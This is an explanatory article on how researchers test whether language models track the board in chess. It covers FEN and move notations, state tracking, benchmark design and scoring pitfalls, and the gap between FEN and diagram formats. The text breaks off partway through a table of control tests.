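# Testing whether language models track the board in rule-based games

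## Board states, chess notation and what counts as tracking

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) in a text. Given the record of a chess game so far, it can add another move, which is often legal and sometimes good. The network may compute where the pieces stand and choose a move for that position, or it may reproduce regularities in the games it trained on without computing any position. Researchers can test which explanation is closer to the truth because the rules of chess determine the exact position after every move, and a short program can compute it. Othello and other games with fixed rules share this property.

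An ordinary chess game record lists the moves but not the positions. To find out what stands on e5 after 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3, a reader has to set up the starting position and play three moves. Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, built a benchmark for this task from ten million games. A network receives only the moves and has to output the full state after each one. Junkin and Nathanson (2025), in *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, describe a model trained on move lists as learning a function from the moves to a position, followed by another from the position to a good move. They offer this as an intuition, not a proof, so whether a particular model works that way has to be tested.

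### Positions in FEN

Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN) describes a chess position in one line of text. The starting position looks like this:

`rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR w KQkq - 0 1`

Spaces divide the line into six fields. (A ply, in the table, is one move by one side.)

| Field | At the start | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Piece placement | `rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/8/8/PPPPPPPP/RNBQKBNR` | The contents of each rank (row), from rank 8 down to rank 1, with slashes between ranks |
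| Side to move | `w` | White moves next; `b` would mean Black |
| Castling rights | `KQkq` | White (capitals) and Black (small letters) may still castle on the king's side and on the queen's side |
| En passant square | `-` | No pawn has just advanced two squares; otherwise, the square it skipped |
| Halfmove clock | `0` | Number of ply since the last capture or pawn move, for the fifty-move draw rule |
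| Fullmove number | `1` | Starts at 1 and rises after each move by Black |

Within a rank the description runs from the a-file (the leftmost column from White's side) to the h-file. Capitals stand for White's pieces and small letters for Black's, with `n` for the knight because `k` is the king. A digit counts consecutive empty squares, so `8` is an empty rank. After White opens with the pawn move e4, the line becomes:

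`rnbqkbnr/pppppppp/8/8/4P3/8/PPPP1PPP/RNBQKBNR b KQkq e3 0 1`

Moving one pawn has changed the text in four places. Rank 4 now has four empty squares, a pawn and three empty squares, rank 2 has a gap, Black is to move, and e3 appears as the square the pawn skipped. The older and more common version of the standard records the skipped square after every double pawn move, while a newer version records it only if an enemy pawn can legally capture there. Under the newer version, the field above would hold a dash, and a strict comparison of the two lines would wrongly report an error.

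Here, the board state means everything needed to determine the legal moves: piece placement, side to move, castling rights and en passant availability. Full FEN also includes the halfmove clock and fullmove number. Placement alone is not enough. After 1. Nf3 Nf6 2. Rg1 Rg8 3. Rh1 Rh8 4. Ng1 Ng8, every piece is back on its starting square, but both king's rooks have moved, so neither player may castle kingside for the rest of the game. The FEN now ends in `w Qq - 8 5`. A model that only recognised the starting arrangement would get the castling rights wrong, even though it placed every piece correctly.

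Even full FEN omits the earlier positions that players need to claim a draw by repetition. Walker and Lyons also leave them out of their target state. The history can change which move is best, but not which moves are legal.

### Moves in SAN, UCI and PGN

Standard Algebraic Notation (SAN) gives the piece and its destination, so a knight's move from g1 to f3 is written `Nf3`. Pawns have no letter, `x` marks a capture, `+` a check and `#` a checkmate. SAN stays short by omitting details that the reader can work out from the position. Suppose White has knights on c3 and g1, and both can move to e2. Moving the g1 knight there is written `Nge2`. But if a black bishop on b4 pins the c3 knight to the king on e1, only the g1 knight can legally move to e2, so the move is written `Ne2` and the reader has to notice the pin to tell which knight moved.

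UCI notation takes its name from the Universal Chess Interface, a protocol that connects chess programs to graphical displays. It gives a move's start and end squares, so a knight moving from g1 to f3 is written `g1f3`. Meyer-Kahlen's *UCI (=universal chess interface)* lists the special cases of White castling on the king's side, written `e1g1`, and a pawn becoming a queen on e8, written `e7e8q`. The squares are never ambiguous, but the notation usually omits what kind of piece is moving and whether it captures anything.

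Portable Game Notation (PGN) is a file format for recording whole games. A PGN file has a header with the players, date and result, followed by numbered moves in Standard Algebraic Notation (SAN). A game that opens with a knight moving to f3 begins `1. Nf3`.

The choice between SAN and UCI affects what an experimenter can observe. In *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking*, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2021) trained a model on UCI moves with each square as one token, so they could stop a game mid-move. One of their prompts is `e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6 f1`. The piece on f1 is a bishop, which the text never mentions, and it can go to e2, d3, c4, b5 or a6. An answer of g1 suggests that the model is tracking the wrong piece on f1, and an answer of g2 suggests that it has lost track of the pawn there.

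### State tracking

State tracking means working out the current state from a starting state and a sequence of moves. Write $s_0$ for the starting state, $m_t$ for the move at ply $t$, and $T$ for the rules of the game, which turn a state and a legal move into the next state. Then

$$s_t = T(s_{t-1}, m_t).$$

Applying this once per ply gives the state after any number of moves. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2025) uses the same recursion and adds an error state for illegal moves. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) defines state tracking more generally, as applying a sequence of actions in order in any finite world, and gives chess as a natural example.

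The starting state need not be the start of a game. An experimenter can supply a middlegame position in FEN and one or more moves to apply to it. *Representation-Aligned Auxiliary Supervision for Language Model Adaptation* (Kim, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) calls the single-move version next-state prediction. A player who already knows the full current position still needs the function $T$ to calculate ahead, because working out "if I take, the rook recaptures" means applying $T$ to moves that nobody has made yet.

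Small errors add up over a game. If a model made each update correctly with probability 0.99, independently, and never recovered from a mistake, it would have the right state after a forty-move game (80 ply) only about 45% of the time. Real networks may not update one move at a time, so this figure only illustrates how demanding long games are.

A chess engine, an ordinary program that plays chess, is an example of a rules simulator. When it receives the line `position startpos moves e2e4 e7e5`, it sets up the pieces on an internal board and plays the two moves there. A model that relies on surface patterns is at the other extreme. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, describe the sceptical view that language models are, in effect, enormous tables of which words tend to follow which.

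A simulator and a model that reproduces common replies can choose different moves when a familiar game takes an unusual turn. After 1. e4 e5 2. Bc4 Nc6 3. Nf3, a common reply is 3...Nf6. If White instead plays 3. Bxf7+, sacrificing the bishop for a pawn, 3...Nf6 is illegal because it leaves Black's king in check. Black's only legal moves are Kxf7 and Ke7. A simulator finds them, but a model that reproduces common replies may well play the knight move, particularly in UCI, where White's move is written `c4f7`, without a plus sign to mark the check.

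A single example like this cannot show whether a model tracks the board, because the model could get it right from surface patterns. The pair `c4f7 e8f7`, in which a bishop captures and the king recaptures, is probably common enough in amateur games for a model to memorize. That shortcut would give the right answer here but fail in a game where Black had already castled and the king was no longer on e8.

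### Four claims about a model and the board

People who say that a model "knows the board" may mean any of four things:

- The model can write out the board when someone asks for it.
- The model's moves fit the board.
- Researchers can decode the board from the model's activations, the numbers the network computes internally while it processes the moves.
- The model uses that decoded board to choose its moves.

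Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for another. The model that Toshniwal and colleagues trained has a vocabulary of 77 tokens: the 64 squares, letters for pieces and promotions, and three special symbols. The vocabulary has no slash and no digits for counting empty squares, so the model could not write a FEN even if it tracked the game perfectly. General-purpose models have the necessary characters, but a wrong answer is still hard to interpret. Harang and colleagues treat a correct reconstruction as strong evidence that the model tracked the state, but they note that a failure may come from formatting or from noise in generating the text.

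A legal move can be weak evidence that a model is tracking the board. Most positions allow dozens of moves, and ordinary developing moves such as Nf6 are legal in many openings, so a model could represent several pieces on the wrong squares and still pick a legal move.

Decoding uses a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as the piece on a given square, from the model's activations. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) summarises earlier work in which simple linear probes recovered piece locations from models trained on PGN games. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the network but not that the network uses it, because activations may correlate with the position as a by-product of some other computation.

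Showing that a model uses its encoded board requires an intervention, in which researchers change the activations and see whether the output changes as predicted. Beckmann and Queloz, writing about language models in general, draw on accounts in which an internal feature represents something only if it plays a causal role in the relevant behaviour and the model exploits it in a way that explains its success. They illustrate this with an experiment on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, in which strongly amplifying a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge led the model to say that it was the bridge. In chess, the equivalent would be to remove a bishop from the encoded board and check whether the model stops proposing moves for it.

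### Tracking in activations and tracking in writing

A general-purpose model can also track a game in writing. Before answering, it can write "after 1. e4 the pawn is on e4" and continue move by move, and everything it has written becomes part of the input for the next token. Internal tracking has to happen in the activations, with no written intermediate steps. Kim and colleagues observed an unprompted form of written tracking in Qwen3-8B, an open model with about eight billion parameters. When asked to find the best move in a position given in FEN, it frequently drew the position as an eight-by-eight diagram in its reasoning before it considered any moves.

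There is a theoretical reason to expect language models to track the board better when they write down intermediate positions. A transformer, the standard design for these models, passes each token through a fixed number of layers, but a longer game needs a longer chain of updates. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) proved that tracking chess in UCI notation is at least as hard as following an arbitrary series of swaps among five objects, by translating the swaps into moves of a rook and four queens. If the complexity class TC⁰ is smaller than NC¹, as is widely conjectured, no transformer of fixed depth can solve that problem for sequences of every length. Writing down intermediate positions gets around this limit by giving the model more passes through its layers.

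The theorem concerns the worst case over sequences of unlimited length, so it does not rule out tracking the board in real games, which are short. Merrill and colleagues also note that SAN may make the task easier, since it adds information such as the type of piece. Toshniwal and colleagues found that their twelve-layer transformer, trained on enough games, located pieces and predicted legal moves with high accuracy without writing out intermediate steps.

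An experimenter has to decide whether the model may write before it answers, and report that decision. Harang and colleagues warn that intermediate reasoning can substantially alter the state a model produces. Probes need the same care, because if the model has already drawn a diagram, a probe on later activations may simply be detecting that diagram.

### Two kinds of model

Most evidence about internal boards comes from small models trained from scratch on game records alone. Toshniwal and colleagues trained a model with the GPT-2 small architecture on at most 200,000 games, and Othello-GPT is a similar network for Othello. These models take little compute to train, and researchers can inspect them and know exactly which games they were trained on. Walker and Lyons also train small networks on chess games, but with the correct state as the target at every ply. Their results therefore show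 what an architecture can learn when it is trained directly on board states, not what it learns about the board from predicting moves.

Most prompt tests use general-purpose models, for which chess is a small part of the training text. Harang and colleagues gave GPT-4o the PGN of real games and asked for the FEN. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen and Llama models of three to eight billion parameters on FEN prediction, which means giving the FEN that results from a sequence of moves. The models scored 0%. In their view, success requires "a faithful internal simulator of chess rules".

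Combining the two bodies of evidence into one verdict on "language models" is mostly a mistake. Finding a decodable board in a network trained only on chess does not show that a general-purpose model has one. A small general-purpose model's failure to write a FEN is not evidence against the chess-only networks, and it is only weak evidence about the far larger models released since.

### Supervised fine-tuning and reward training

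Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains an existing model further on prompts paired with the desired answers, to make it more likely to reproduce those answers. For example, Junkin and Nathanson fine-tuned a Llama model on positions in FEN and penalised it only for errors in the tokens of the engine's best move.

In reward training, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Hwang and colleagues use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which draws several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score better than the rest of the group.

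Researchers often use supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning in turn. *ChessArena* (2025) trained Qwen3-8B with SFT on conversations about chess, then with SFT on selected games played by language models, and finally with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. When the target answer or the score concerns only the move, neither method directly corrects the model's representation of the board. For example, if a model plays a bad move because it has the bishop on the wrong square, a low score marks the move as bad without showing where the bishop is.

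## Building and scoring a FEN prediction test

A FEN prediction test asks a model for the whole position and compares its answer with the FEN that a chess program computes, to find which pieces the model has on the wrong squares. Anyone with a file of games and a free chess library can produce thousands of test items. But the same model can get very different scores on the same games, depending on what experimenters put in the prompt and which mistakes they count.

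### Choosing the task

The moves can start from a given position or from the beginning of a game. Hwang and colleagues supplied a position in FEN and asked for the position after one to five more moves. PGN2FEN, Aidan Cooper's 2025 benchmark, supplies only a list of moves. Starting from a FEN isolates the model's ability to update the board, because the prompt contains the starting state and the model can copy most of the answer from it. However, the model may misread the FEN before it applies any moves.

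A move list that begins at move one avoids that risk, since every game starts from the same position, but a model could recall the answer without tracking anything. For example, the position after 1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6 3. Bb5, an opening called the Ruy Lopez, must appear with its FEN on many web pages. *ChessQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025), a benchmark of 50 chess tasks for language models, made recall less likely by taking its test fragments from real games, starting only after the first 30 ply, and giving the model the FEN at that point.

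The number of moves largely sets the difficulty. ChessQA has separate tasks for 1–5, 6–10 and 11–15 ply, with 100 items in each. Reporting a score for each length helps to separate errors in applying moves from errors that would occur anyway. Suppose that a model reads the position and writes a well-formed FEN with probability $c$, and gets each update right with probability $p$, all independently. Its accuracy after $n$ ply is

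$$A(n) = c\,p^n.$$

A model that scored 73% at 5 ply and 49% at 15 would have $p \approx 0.96$ and $c \approx 0.9$. It would fail about one item in ten even with no moves to apply. Real scores will not follow the curve exactly. With 100 items per length, a score near 90% has a margin of error of about six points either way.

The choice of move notation affects what the test measures. In UCI, the five moves of the Ruy Lopez are `e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1b5`. Except in castling, en passant and promotion, the model can update the piece placement by moving whatever is on the first square to the second, without using the rules for how pieces move. In SAN, the last move is `Bb5`, and the model has to determine which white bishop can reach b5. UCI therefore comes closer to testing board tracking separately from knowledge of the rules. The halfmove clock is harder to track in UCI, however, because the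 notation does not mark the captures and pawn moves that reset it.

Wen and colleagues chose UCI because the text of a UCI move does not depend on the position, which makes answers easier to parse and score. Hwang and colleagues used SAN.

Positions from real games are easy to collect and represent ordinary chess, but some rules rarely come up in them. A hundred fragments of fifteen ply may include hardly any promotions or en passant captures, so a model could score well without handling either. An experimenter can fill the gap with constructed items, such as one in which White captures the rook on h8 before it has moved. Black then loses the right to castle kingside although neither the king nor that rook has moved, and a model that updates castling rights only when a king or rook moves will get the castling field wrong. Walker and Lyons, who test their own networks on random legal games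 as well as human ones, also suggest targeted tests of castling, en passant and promotion.

Public games may be in the model's training text. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, use puzzles from the public Lichess database and acknowledge that they cannot rule out that models saw them during training. They provide scripts that build fresh test sets from newer games. The same approach works for FEN prediction, since a chess library can compute the correct FEN for any new game.

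ChessQA's prompts ask the model to analyse the position step by step and finish with a line that begins "FINAL ANSWER:", so the model can track the board in writing. Even the runs with the models' thinking mode switched off used this prompt, so none of them tested tracking without written steps. To test that, the experimenter has to switch off any hidden reasoning and require the model to write the FEN first. The format still helps the model somewhat, because the model generates the FEN token by token and can work out rank 1 after finishing rank 8.

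If the model is allowed to write before it answers, the token limit must be high enough for it to finish. ChessQA allowed up to 32,000 tokens in thinking mode and 8,192 otherwise. In experiments by Lesort and colleagues, the average answer to the same puzzles ranged from 12 tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5 to more than 8,000 for Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor. A limit set to suit Haiku would cut Muse Spark off before it answered, and a scoring script would count the missing answer as a wrong position.

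### A worked example

Each move from the starting position to the Ruy Lopez changes two ranks of the piece placement and some of the other five FEN fields. The table follows the older en passant convention.

| Move | Ranks that change | Other fields after the move |
|---|---|---|
| 1. e4 | Rank 4 becomes `4P3`, rank 2 `PPPP1PPP` | `b KQkq e3 0 1` |
| 1...e5 | Rank 7 becomes `pppp1ppp`, rank 5 `4p3` | `w KQkq e6 0 2` |
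| 2. Nf3 | Rank 3 becomes `5N2`, rank 1 `RNBQKB1R` | `b KQkq - 1 2` |
| 2...Nc6 | Rank 8 becomes `r1bqkbnr`, rank 6 `2n5` | `w KQkq - 2 3` |
| 3. Bb5 | Rank 5 becomes `1B2p3`, rank 1 `RNBQK2R` | `b KQkq - 3 3` |

The correct answer is:

`r1bqkbnr/pppp1ppp/2n5/1B2p3/4P3/5N2/PPPP1PPP/RNBQK2R b KQkq - 3 3`

A model can go wrong in any of the six fields. These are plausible mistakes:

| Field | Correct | Wrong | What may have happened |
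|---|---|---|---|
| Piece placement, rank 1 | `RNBQK2R` | `RNBQKB1R` | The model added the bishop on b5 but left it on f1 too |
| Piece placement, rank 5 | `1B2p3` | `1B3p2` | It miscounted the empty squares and put Black's pawn on f5 |
| Piece placement, rank 5 | `1B2p3` | `1B2p2` | It described only seven squares |
| Side to move | `b` | `w` | It did not switch sides after White's last move |
| Castling rights | `KQkq` | `kq` | It treated White as having castled, perhaps because f1 and g1 are empty |
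| En passant square | `-` | `e6` | It kept the square from Black's first move |
| Halfmove clock | `3` | `5` | It counted every ply, including the two pawn moves |
| Fullmove number | `3` | `4` | It raised the number after White's move |

Strong models miscount empty squares too. In one ChessQA item, rank 6 reads `p2bp1Np`, which puts a white knight on g6. GPT-5, with thinking on, wrote that the knight was on f6, as though the `1` were missing. The task asked for a tactical pattern, not a FEN, but the same error would make a FEN answer wrong.

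Some errors can be detected without knowing the correct answer. A FEN is malformed if a rank does not add up to eight squares or a field is missing, and a position with two white kings is impossible. It helps to report these answers separately from valid but incorrect positions, because the remedies differ. Kim and colleagues similarly report format compliance, the share of answers in the requested format, alongside accuracy.

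### What each score counts

The strictest score is exact match on the whole FEN, which counts an answer as wrong even if only the halfmove clock is off by one. Exact match on the first four fields covers the board state and ignores the two counters. Wen and colleagues use these four fields to recognise duplicate positions in another part of their benchmark.

A looser score counts only the piece placement, which makes sense when the task leaves the other FEN fields open. In *RetroChessBench* (Pricope, 2026), for example, a model has to construct a game that ends in a given arrangement of pieces, and the checker replays the game and compares only the final placement. In a tracking test, the moves determine every field, so a placement score leaves out part of the state.

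Partial credit goes further. Kim and colleagues divide the number of correct ranks by eight. An experimenter can also expand the digits into empty squares and count how many of the 64 squares are right. Here is how five wrong answers to the worked example would fare:

| Answer | Full FEN | First four fields | Piece placement | Ranks | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfmove clock is 5, all else correct | Wrong | Right | Right | 8/8 | 64/64 |
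| White to move, all else correct | Wrong | Wrong | Right | 8/8 | 64/64 |
| Bishop on both b5 and f1 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 7/8 | 63/64 |
| Position before 3. Bb5 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 6/8 | 62/64 |
| Starting position | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0/8 | 54/64 |

The bottom row shows that a poor prediction can still get a high square score. A model that ignored all five moves and wrote out the starting position would get 84% of the squares right. An empty board always scores at least 50%, since a chess position never has more than 32 pieces. The starting position gets a rank score of 0 because these five moves change every rank.

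Rank scoring can also mislead when the prompt supplies a FEN and asks for the result of a single move. A move changes at most two of the eight ranks, so a model that copied the FEN unchanged would score at least 75%, and a model that scores 80% may have learned very little about moving pieces. Any report of partial credit should therefore include the score for copying the input.

High accuracy per square can also conceal a large number of wrong boards. Suppose a model gets 99.2% of squares right and its errors are independent. The chance that all 64 squares are right is

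$$0.992^{64} \approx 0.60.$$

Four boards in ten would contain at least one mistake. To get 90% of boards fully right, the model would need about 99.84% accuracy per square.

Independence is a poor assumption because one misplaced piece usually makes two squares wrong, the one where it should be and the one where the model put it. At 99.2% accuracy, the average board has about 0.51 wrong squares. If these always came in pairs, and the pairs fell at random, about 77% of boards would be fully right. The share would be higher if the model tracked most games perfectly and lost track of the board completely in a few. Without any assumption about how errors cluster, we know only that at least about 49% of boards are fully right, a minimum reached when every wrong board has exactly one wrong square. Readers therefore can't tell from per-square accuracy alone how often the model gets the whole board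 right.

None of these scores reflects how much an error matters. A missing queen counts as one wrong square, the same as a missing pawn. Harang and colleagues propose comparing the moves that the predicted and true positions allow. If 95% of the legal moves in the true position are also legal in the predicted one, and this rate holds at every later step, only about 60% of legal ten-ply sequences remain legal from the predicted position. This measure gives more weight to errors that change play, but it is less informative about which square is wrong.

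### Conventions that fail correct answers

Exact match assumes that each position has one correct FEN, but software follows different en passant conventions. After 1. e4, chesslablab's *Getting Started*, a guide to a PHP chess library, shows a FEN that ends in `b KQkq e3`. The library follows the older standard for en passant and leaves out both counters. The widely used Python library python-chess has a setting for the older standard, but by default it writes a dash in this position. Walker and Lyons likewise mark an en passant square only when a capture is legal.

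The two conventions agree when an en passant capture is possible. After 1. e4 a6 2. e5 d5, White's pawn on e5 can capture en passant, so both give `d6`. A dash here would be a real error because it removes a legal move.

ChessQA prompts models for "the exact resulting FEN" without specifying a convention for the en passant field, and its only example answer is the starting position, where that field is a dash under either convention. Wen and colleagues built the benchmark with python-chess and score answers by exact text match. If they used the library's default setting, a model that follows the older standard is marked wrong whenever the final move is a two-square pawn advance that allows no en passant capture. This would affect only a small share of items, but it could matter when comparing two models that both score above 95%.

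One fix is to specify the convention in the prompt. Another is to load the answer into a chess library and write it out again, so that `e3` and the dash come out the same. But the library may also correct real mistakes. In the Ruy Lopez example, a leftover `e6` allows no capture, so python-chess would replace it with a dash and the wrong answer would pass. A safer checker accepts either convention when the last move was a double pawn advance and rejects every other mismatch. It should also check for all six fields before correcting anything, so the experimenter can see how often the model left some out.

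Changing the example answer in the prompt seems to matter less. Wen and colleagues replaced the examples throughout ChessQA and retested two models on the whole benchmark. Claude 3.5 Haiku stayed at 14.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 24.1% to 23.4%.

### A score of zero for six small models

Hwang and colleagues used FEN prediction to find out why their training runs on chess puzzles had stalled. They tested Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, each as a base model, trained to continue text, and as an instruct model, trained further to follow instructions. All six scored 0.0%, which suggests that they failed even on items where they had to track only one move.

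The result is good evidence that these models could not do the task as Hwang and colleagues set it, but weaker evidence about why. In describing the task, they don't say which FEN fields had to match, how they handled en passant or how many positions they used. If they required all six fields, a model could have placed every piece correctly and still failed because it got the halfmove clock wrong. The number of positions matters because a model that gets none of 100 right could still have a true success rate of up to about 3%, at the 95% confidence level. With 1,000 positions, that limit falls to about 0.3%.

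Formatting problems probably explain part of the base models' zero on FEN prediction. In a companion task, Hwang and colleagues asked each model to pick the better of two candidate moves in a position. Guessing would give 50%, but the base version of Llama3.1-8B scored 12.7%, most likely because it often failed to give a usable answer. The instruct version scored 52.4%, so it could evidently return a single move in the right format, yet it still scored zero on FEN prediction. Because a FEN is much longer than a move and easier to garble, that zero doesn't establish whether the instruct models had failed to track the board.

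Because every score was zero, the results don't show whether the eight-billion-parameter model came closer to the right answer than the three-billion one, or whether one move was easier than five. Partial credit would have helped, provided that the experimenters also reported the score a model would get by copying the input.

Kim and colleagues asked another small model, Qwen3-8B, to apply a single move and gave partial credit by rank. The model averaged 3.9% when given a FEN and 47.4% when given the same positions as board diagrams. Copying the FEN unchanged would have scored at least 75%, so the model must have garbled or failed to produce the position in most of its answers, which is worse than putting one piece on the wrong square.

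Small models can learn the conversion if trained on it. *ChessGPT* (Feng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) included converting PGN and UCI move lists to FEN among the tasks in a set of 1.9 million examples, and its chess-trained models did this with high accuracy. The zero score therefore reflects what six general-purpose models had learned from ordinary training, rather than the most a network of that size can do. A high score is also less surprising from a model trained on FEN conversion than from one that was not.

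### Stronger models and longer sequences

Hwang and colleagues tested small models, and much larger ones had already done far better by late 2025. Wen and colleagues ran 15 models on ChessQA. GPT-5 with thinking scored 97% on its Structural category, which includes state-update tasks as well as listing the pieces, finding legal moves and detecting checks.

The published category score sets a lower bound on GPT-5's accuracy at each length. The category has 11 tasks of 100 items each, so a score of 97% means about 33 wrong answers. Even if all 33 were among the 300 state-update items, GPT-5 would have produced the right FEN in 89% of them. If all 33 were in the group with 11–15 ply, its accuracy there would still have been about 67%. The true figures are probably higher, since some of the mistakes presumably came from the other eight tasks. This suggests that the best models of 2025 were capable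 of FEN prediction over a dozen or so ply.

The score depends on the room a model has to write and the move notation, as well as model size. GPT-5 could write out intermediate positions, and the moves were given in UCI, which makes updating the board easier. With thinking off, its accuracy across all of ChessQA fell from 79.3% to 44.0%, and its average response shrank from about 9,100 tokens to 1,200. Those overall scores mix FEN prediction with much harder tasks, so the drop on FEN prediction alone may have been smaller or larger. Still, the 97% is evidence that GPT-5 could track a position with the help of writing, but only weak evidence about how well it could do so without writing.

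The main published tests differ enough that their scores are not comparable:

| Test | Starting point | Moves to apply | Scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | FEN | 1–5, in SAN | Accuracy of the resulting FEN, fields not specified |
| Wen and colleagues | FEN, after at least 30 ply of a real game | 1–15, in UCI | Exact match on the full FEN |
| Kim and colleagues | FEN or board diagram | 1 | Exact match and share of correct ranks |
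| PGN2FEN | Move list only | A game record, in SAN | Exact match on the FEN, with a legality check |

PGN2FEN comes closest to testing whether a model can follow a game from its record, because the model is never given a position. In their survey of earlier benchmarks, Wen and colleagues describe it as exposing failures of legality and reconstruction over long sequences. ChessQA cannot show such failures because it gives the model the correct position and then covers at most 15 more ply, so a model could do well on it and still lose track of an 80-ply game.

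The evidence for the strongest models of 2026 is indirect. Pricope cites the October 2026 ChessBench ranking, in which GPT-6 Astra has an Elo rating of 1745 on its highest reasoning setting. Elo ratings are based on game results, and 1745 is roughly the level of a solid club player. A model could hardly play that well without a largely correct idea of the position, but the rating does not measure how often it could write out an exact FEN.

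Pricope's own benchmark is much harder than following a game, because the model is given a final position and has to work out how a game could have reached it. GPT-6 Astra gave the wrong final answer in 22 of 24 attempts without tools, but this is poor evidence that it tracks the board badly. In one failed attempt with code execution available, the model constructed a legal game of 47 ply when the problem required 45, then wrongly argued that 45 was impossible. The mistake was in its argument about which games are possible, and the code may have tracked the board for it.

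Lesort and colleagues also tested recent models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, which solved 55% of their puzzles. But their prompts give the current position in FEN and list every legal move, so the model never has to update a position from a game record. Neither this score nor the ChessBench rating can replace a FEN prediction test.

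## Separating trouble with the notation from a lost board

A model may write a wrong FEN because it has lost track of the pieces, or because it has the right position but cannot write it in this notation. Either could explain the 0.0% that Hwang and colleagues measured in six small models. To tell these apart, an experimenter can give the same position in another format, or break the task into smaller steps and find the first one that fails.

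### Why FEN is awkward for a language model

The usual alternative is a plain-text diagram with one symbol per square, often called an ASCII board. The Ruy Lopez position, with Black to move, looks like this:

```
r . b q k b n r
p p p p . p p p
. . n . . . . .
. B . . p . . .
. . . . P . . .
. . . . . N . .
P P P P . P P P
R N B Q K . . R
```

In the diagram, Black's pawn on e5 is the fifth symbol in its row. In FEN the row is `1B2p3`, so a model has to add one empty square, a bishop and two more empty squares to work out that the pawn is on the fifth square.

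Writing a new position takes arithmetic too. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a knight on f3 captures on e5, and rank 3 changes from `2N2N2` to `2N5` because the vacated square joins the two empty squares on each side of it. A model that only deleted the knight would write `2N22`, a rank of seven squares. The capture also changes rank 5, so one move alters two separate parts of the line. In the diagram, the same move changes two symbols and leaves the rest in place.

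The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, causes further trouble because it merges common sequences of characters without regard to squares. Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026), in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, show that Qwen2.5's tokenizer merges `PPP` into one token and `RK` into another. The model receives three pawns as a single token and must have learned from other text what that token contains. Spaces between the characters prevent the merging, but then a digit takes two tokens and a piece takes one. Diagrams have a smaller version of the problem, because a dot at the end of a row merges with the line break but a piece letter does not. Dionisopoulos and colleagues noticed this late in their project and recommend a space before each line break.

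Junkin and Nathanson found that tokenization can determine whether training works. Their Llama and Pythia models failed to learn from FEN with the standard tokenizers, which merge `pk` into one token. Training succeeded after they split the text into single characters and replaced the digits with dots, so that `r1bqk2r` became `r.bqk..r`. Because they made both changes together, their result doesn't show which one mattered more. The chess network in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) also uses dots for empty squares. Its boards always take 64 characters, so each square has a fixed place in the text.

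### The measured gap between FEN and a diagram

Before fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B got 47.4% with diagrams and 3.9% with FEN on Kim and colleagues' one-move task, scored by correct ranks. Other models of various sizes and families also did better with diagrams. The gap was smaller for larger models but still substantial.

Format compliance was also higher for diagrams, which may explain much of the gap. Suppose unusable answers scored zero and every usable answer scored at least 75%, the score for copying the old board. Then at most about 5% of the FEN answers and 63% of the diagram answers were usable. The 3.9% may therefore reflect Qwen3-8B's ability to produce a FEN at all more than its knowledge of where the pieces went.

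Fine-tuning removed the formatting problem. Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on worked examples of the same task, with shorter or longer written reasoning. The table gives the better of the two results for each format. The answers contain only the piece placement, so exact match here ignores castling rights and the other fields.

| Input and answer | Format compliance | Exact match | Correct ranks |
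|---|---|---|---|
| FEN to FEN | 100% | 61.3% | 93.0% |
| Diagram to diagram | 100% | 93.4% | 98.8% |
| FEN to FEN, with a diagram in the reasoning | 100% | 91.2% | 98.1% |

The first and last rows have the same input and the same kind of answer, and the responses were of similar length, but working through a diagram cut the share of wrong boards from 38.7% to 8.8%. This is the best evidence that the notation itself was the obstacle, since the rules for moving the pieces were the same in both cases. Wrong answers in the first row also averaged about 1.4 wrong ranks, as you would expect if the model copied the unchanged ranks correctly and made mistakes in one or both of the ranks it had to rewrite.

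Longer reasoning raised exact match from 53.9% to 61.3% with FEN but lowered it from 93.4% to 71.3% with diagrams. The longer diagram examples go through the board rank by rank before and after the move, then print it twice more, which gives the model more chances to drop a symbol.

Other experiments found little or no advantage for diagrams. Dionisopoulos and colleagues got similar scores with FEN, spaced FEN and a diagram in preliminary tests of Qwen2.5, though the untrained model was so weak at chess that a difference would have been hard to see. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), where models play games, Grok 3 Mini did about equally well with either format, and o4-mini did 6.7% better with FEN than with an ASCII board. Even the fine-tuned Qwen3-8B of Kim and colleagues found the best move in 18.1% of positions with either notation when they trained and tested it on the same notation.

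All of these tasks end in a move or a choice between moves, so the model only has to read a position, whereas in next-state prediction it also has to write one. The difference suggests that writing FEN is a large part of the difficulty, at least for small models, and that a low FEN prediction score is weak evidence that a model reads FEN badly.

### Five control tests

An experimenter can find where a model fails by giving it five tasks of increasing difficulty on the same position. The tasks here use the Ruy Lopez position shown above, with moves in UCI notation.

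| Task | Correct answer | What a first failure here suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the FEN | The same line | The model cannot reproduce the string or follow the format |
| Convert it to a diagram | Rank 5 becomes `. B . . p . . .` | It cannot expand the digits or split the tokens into pieces |
| Name the piece on b5 | White bishop | It cannot find a square from its coordinates |
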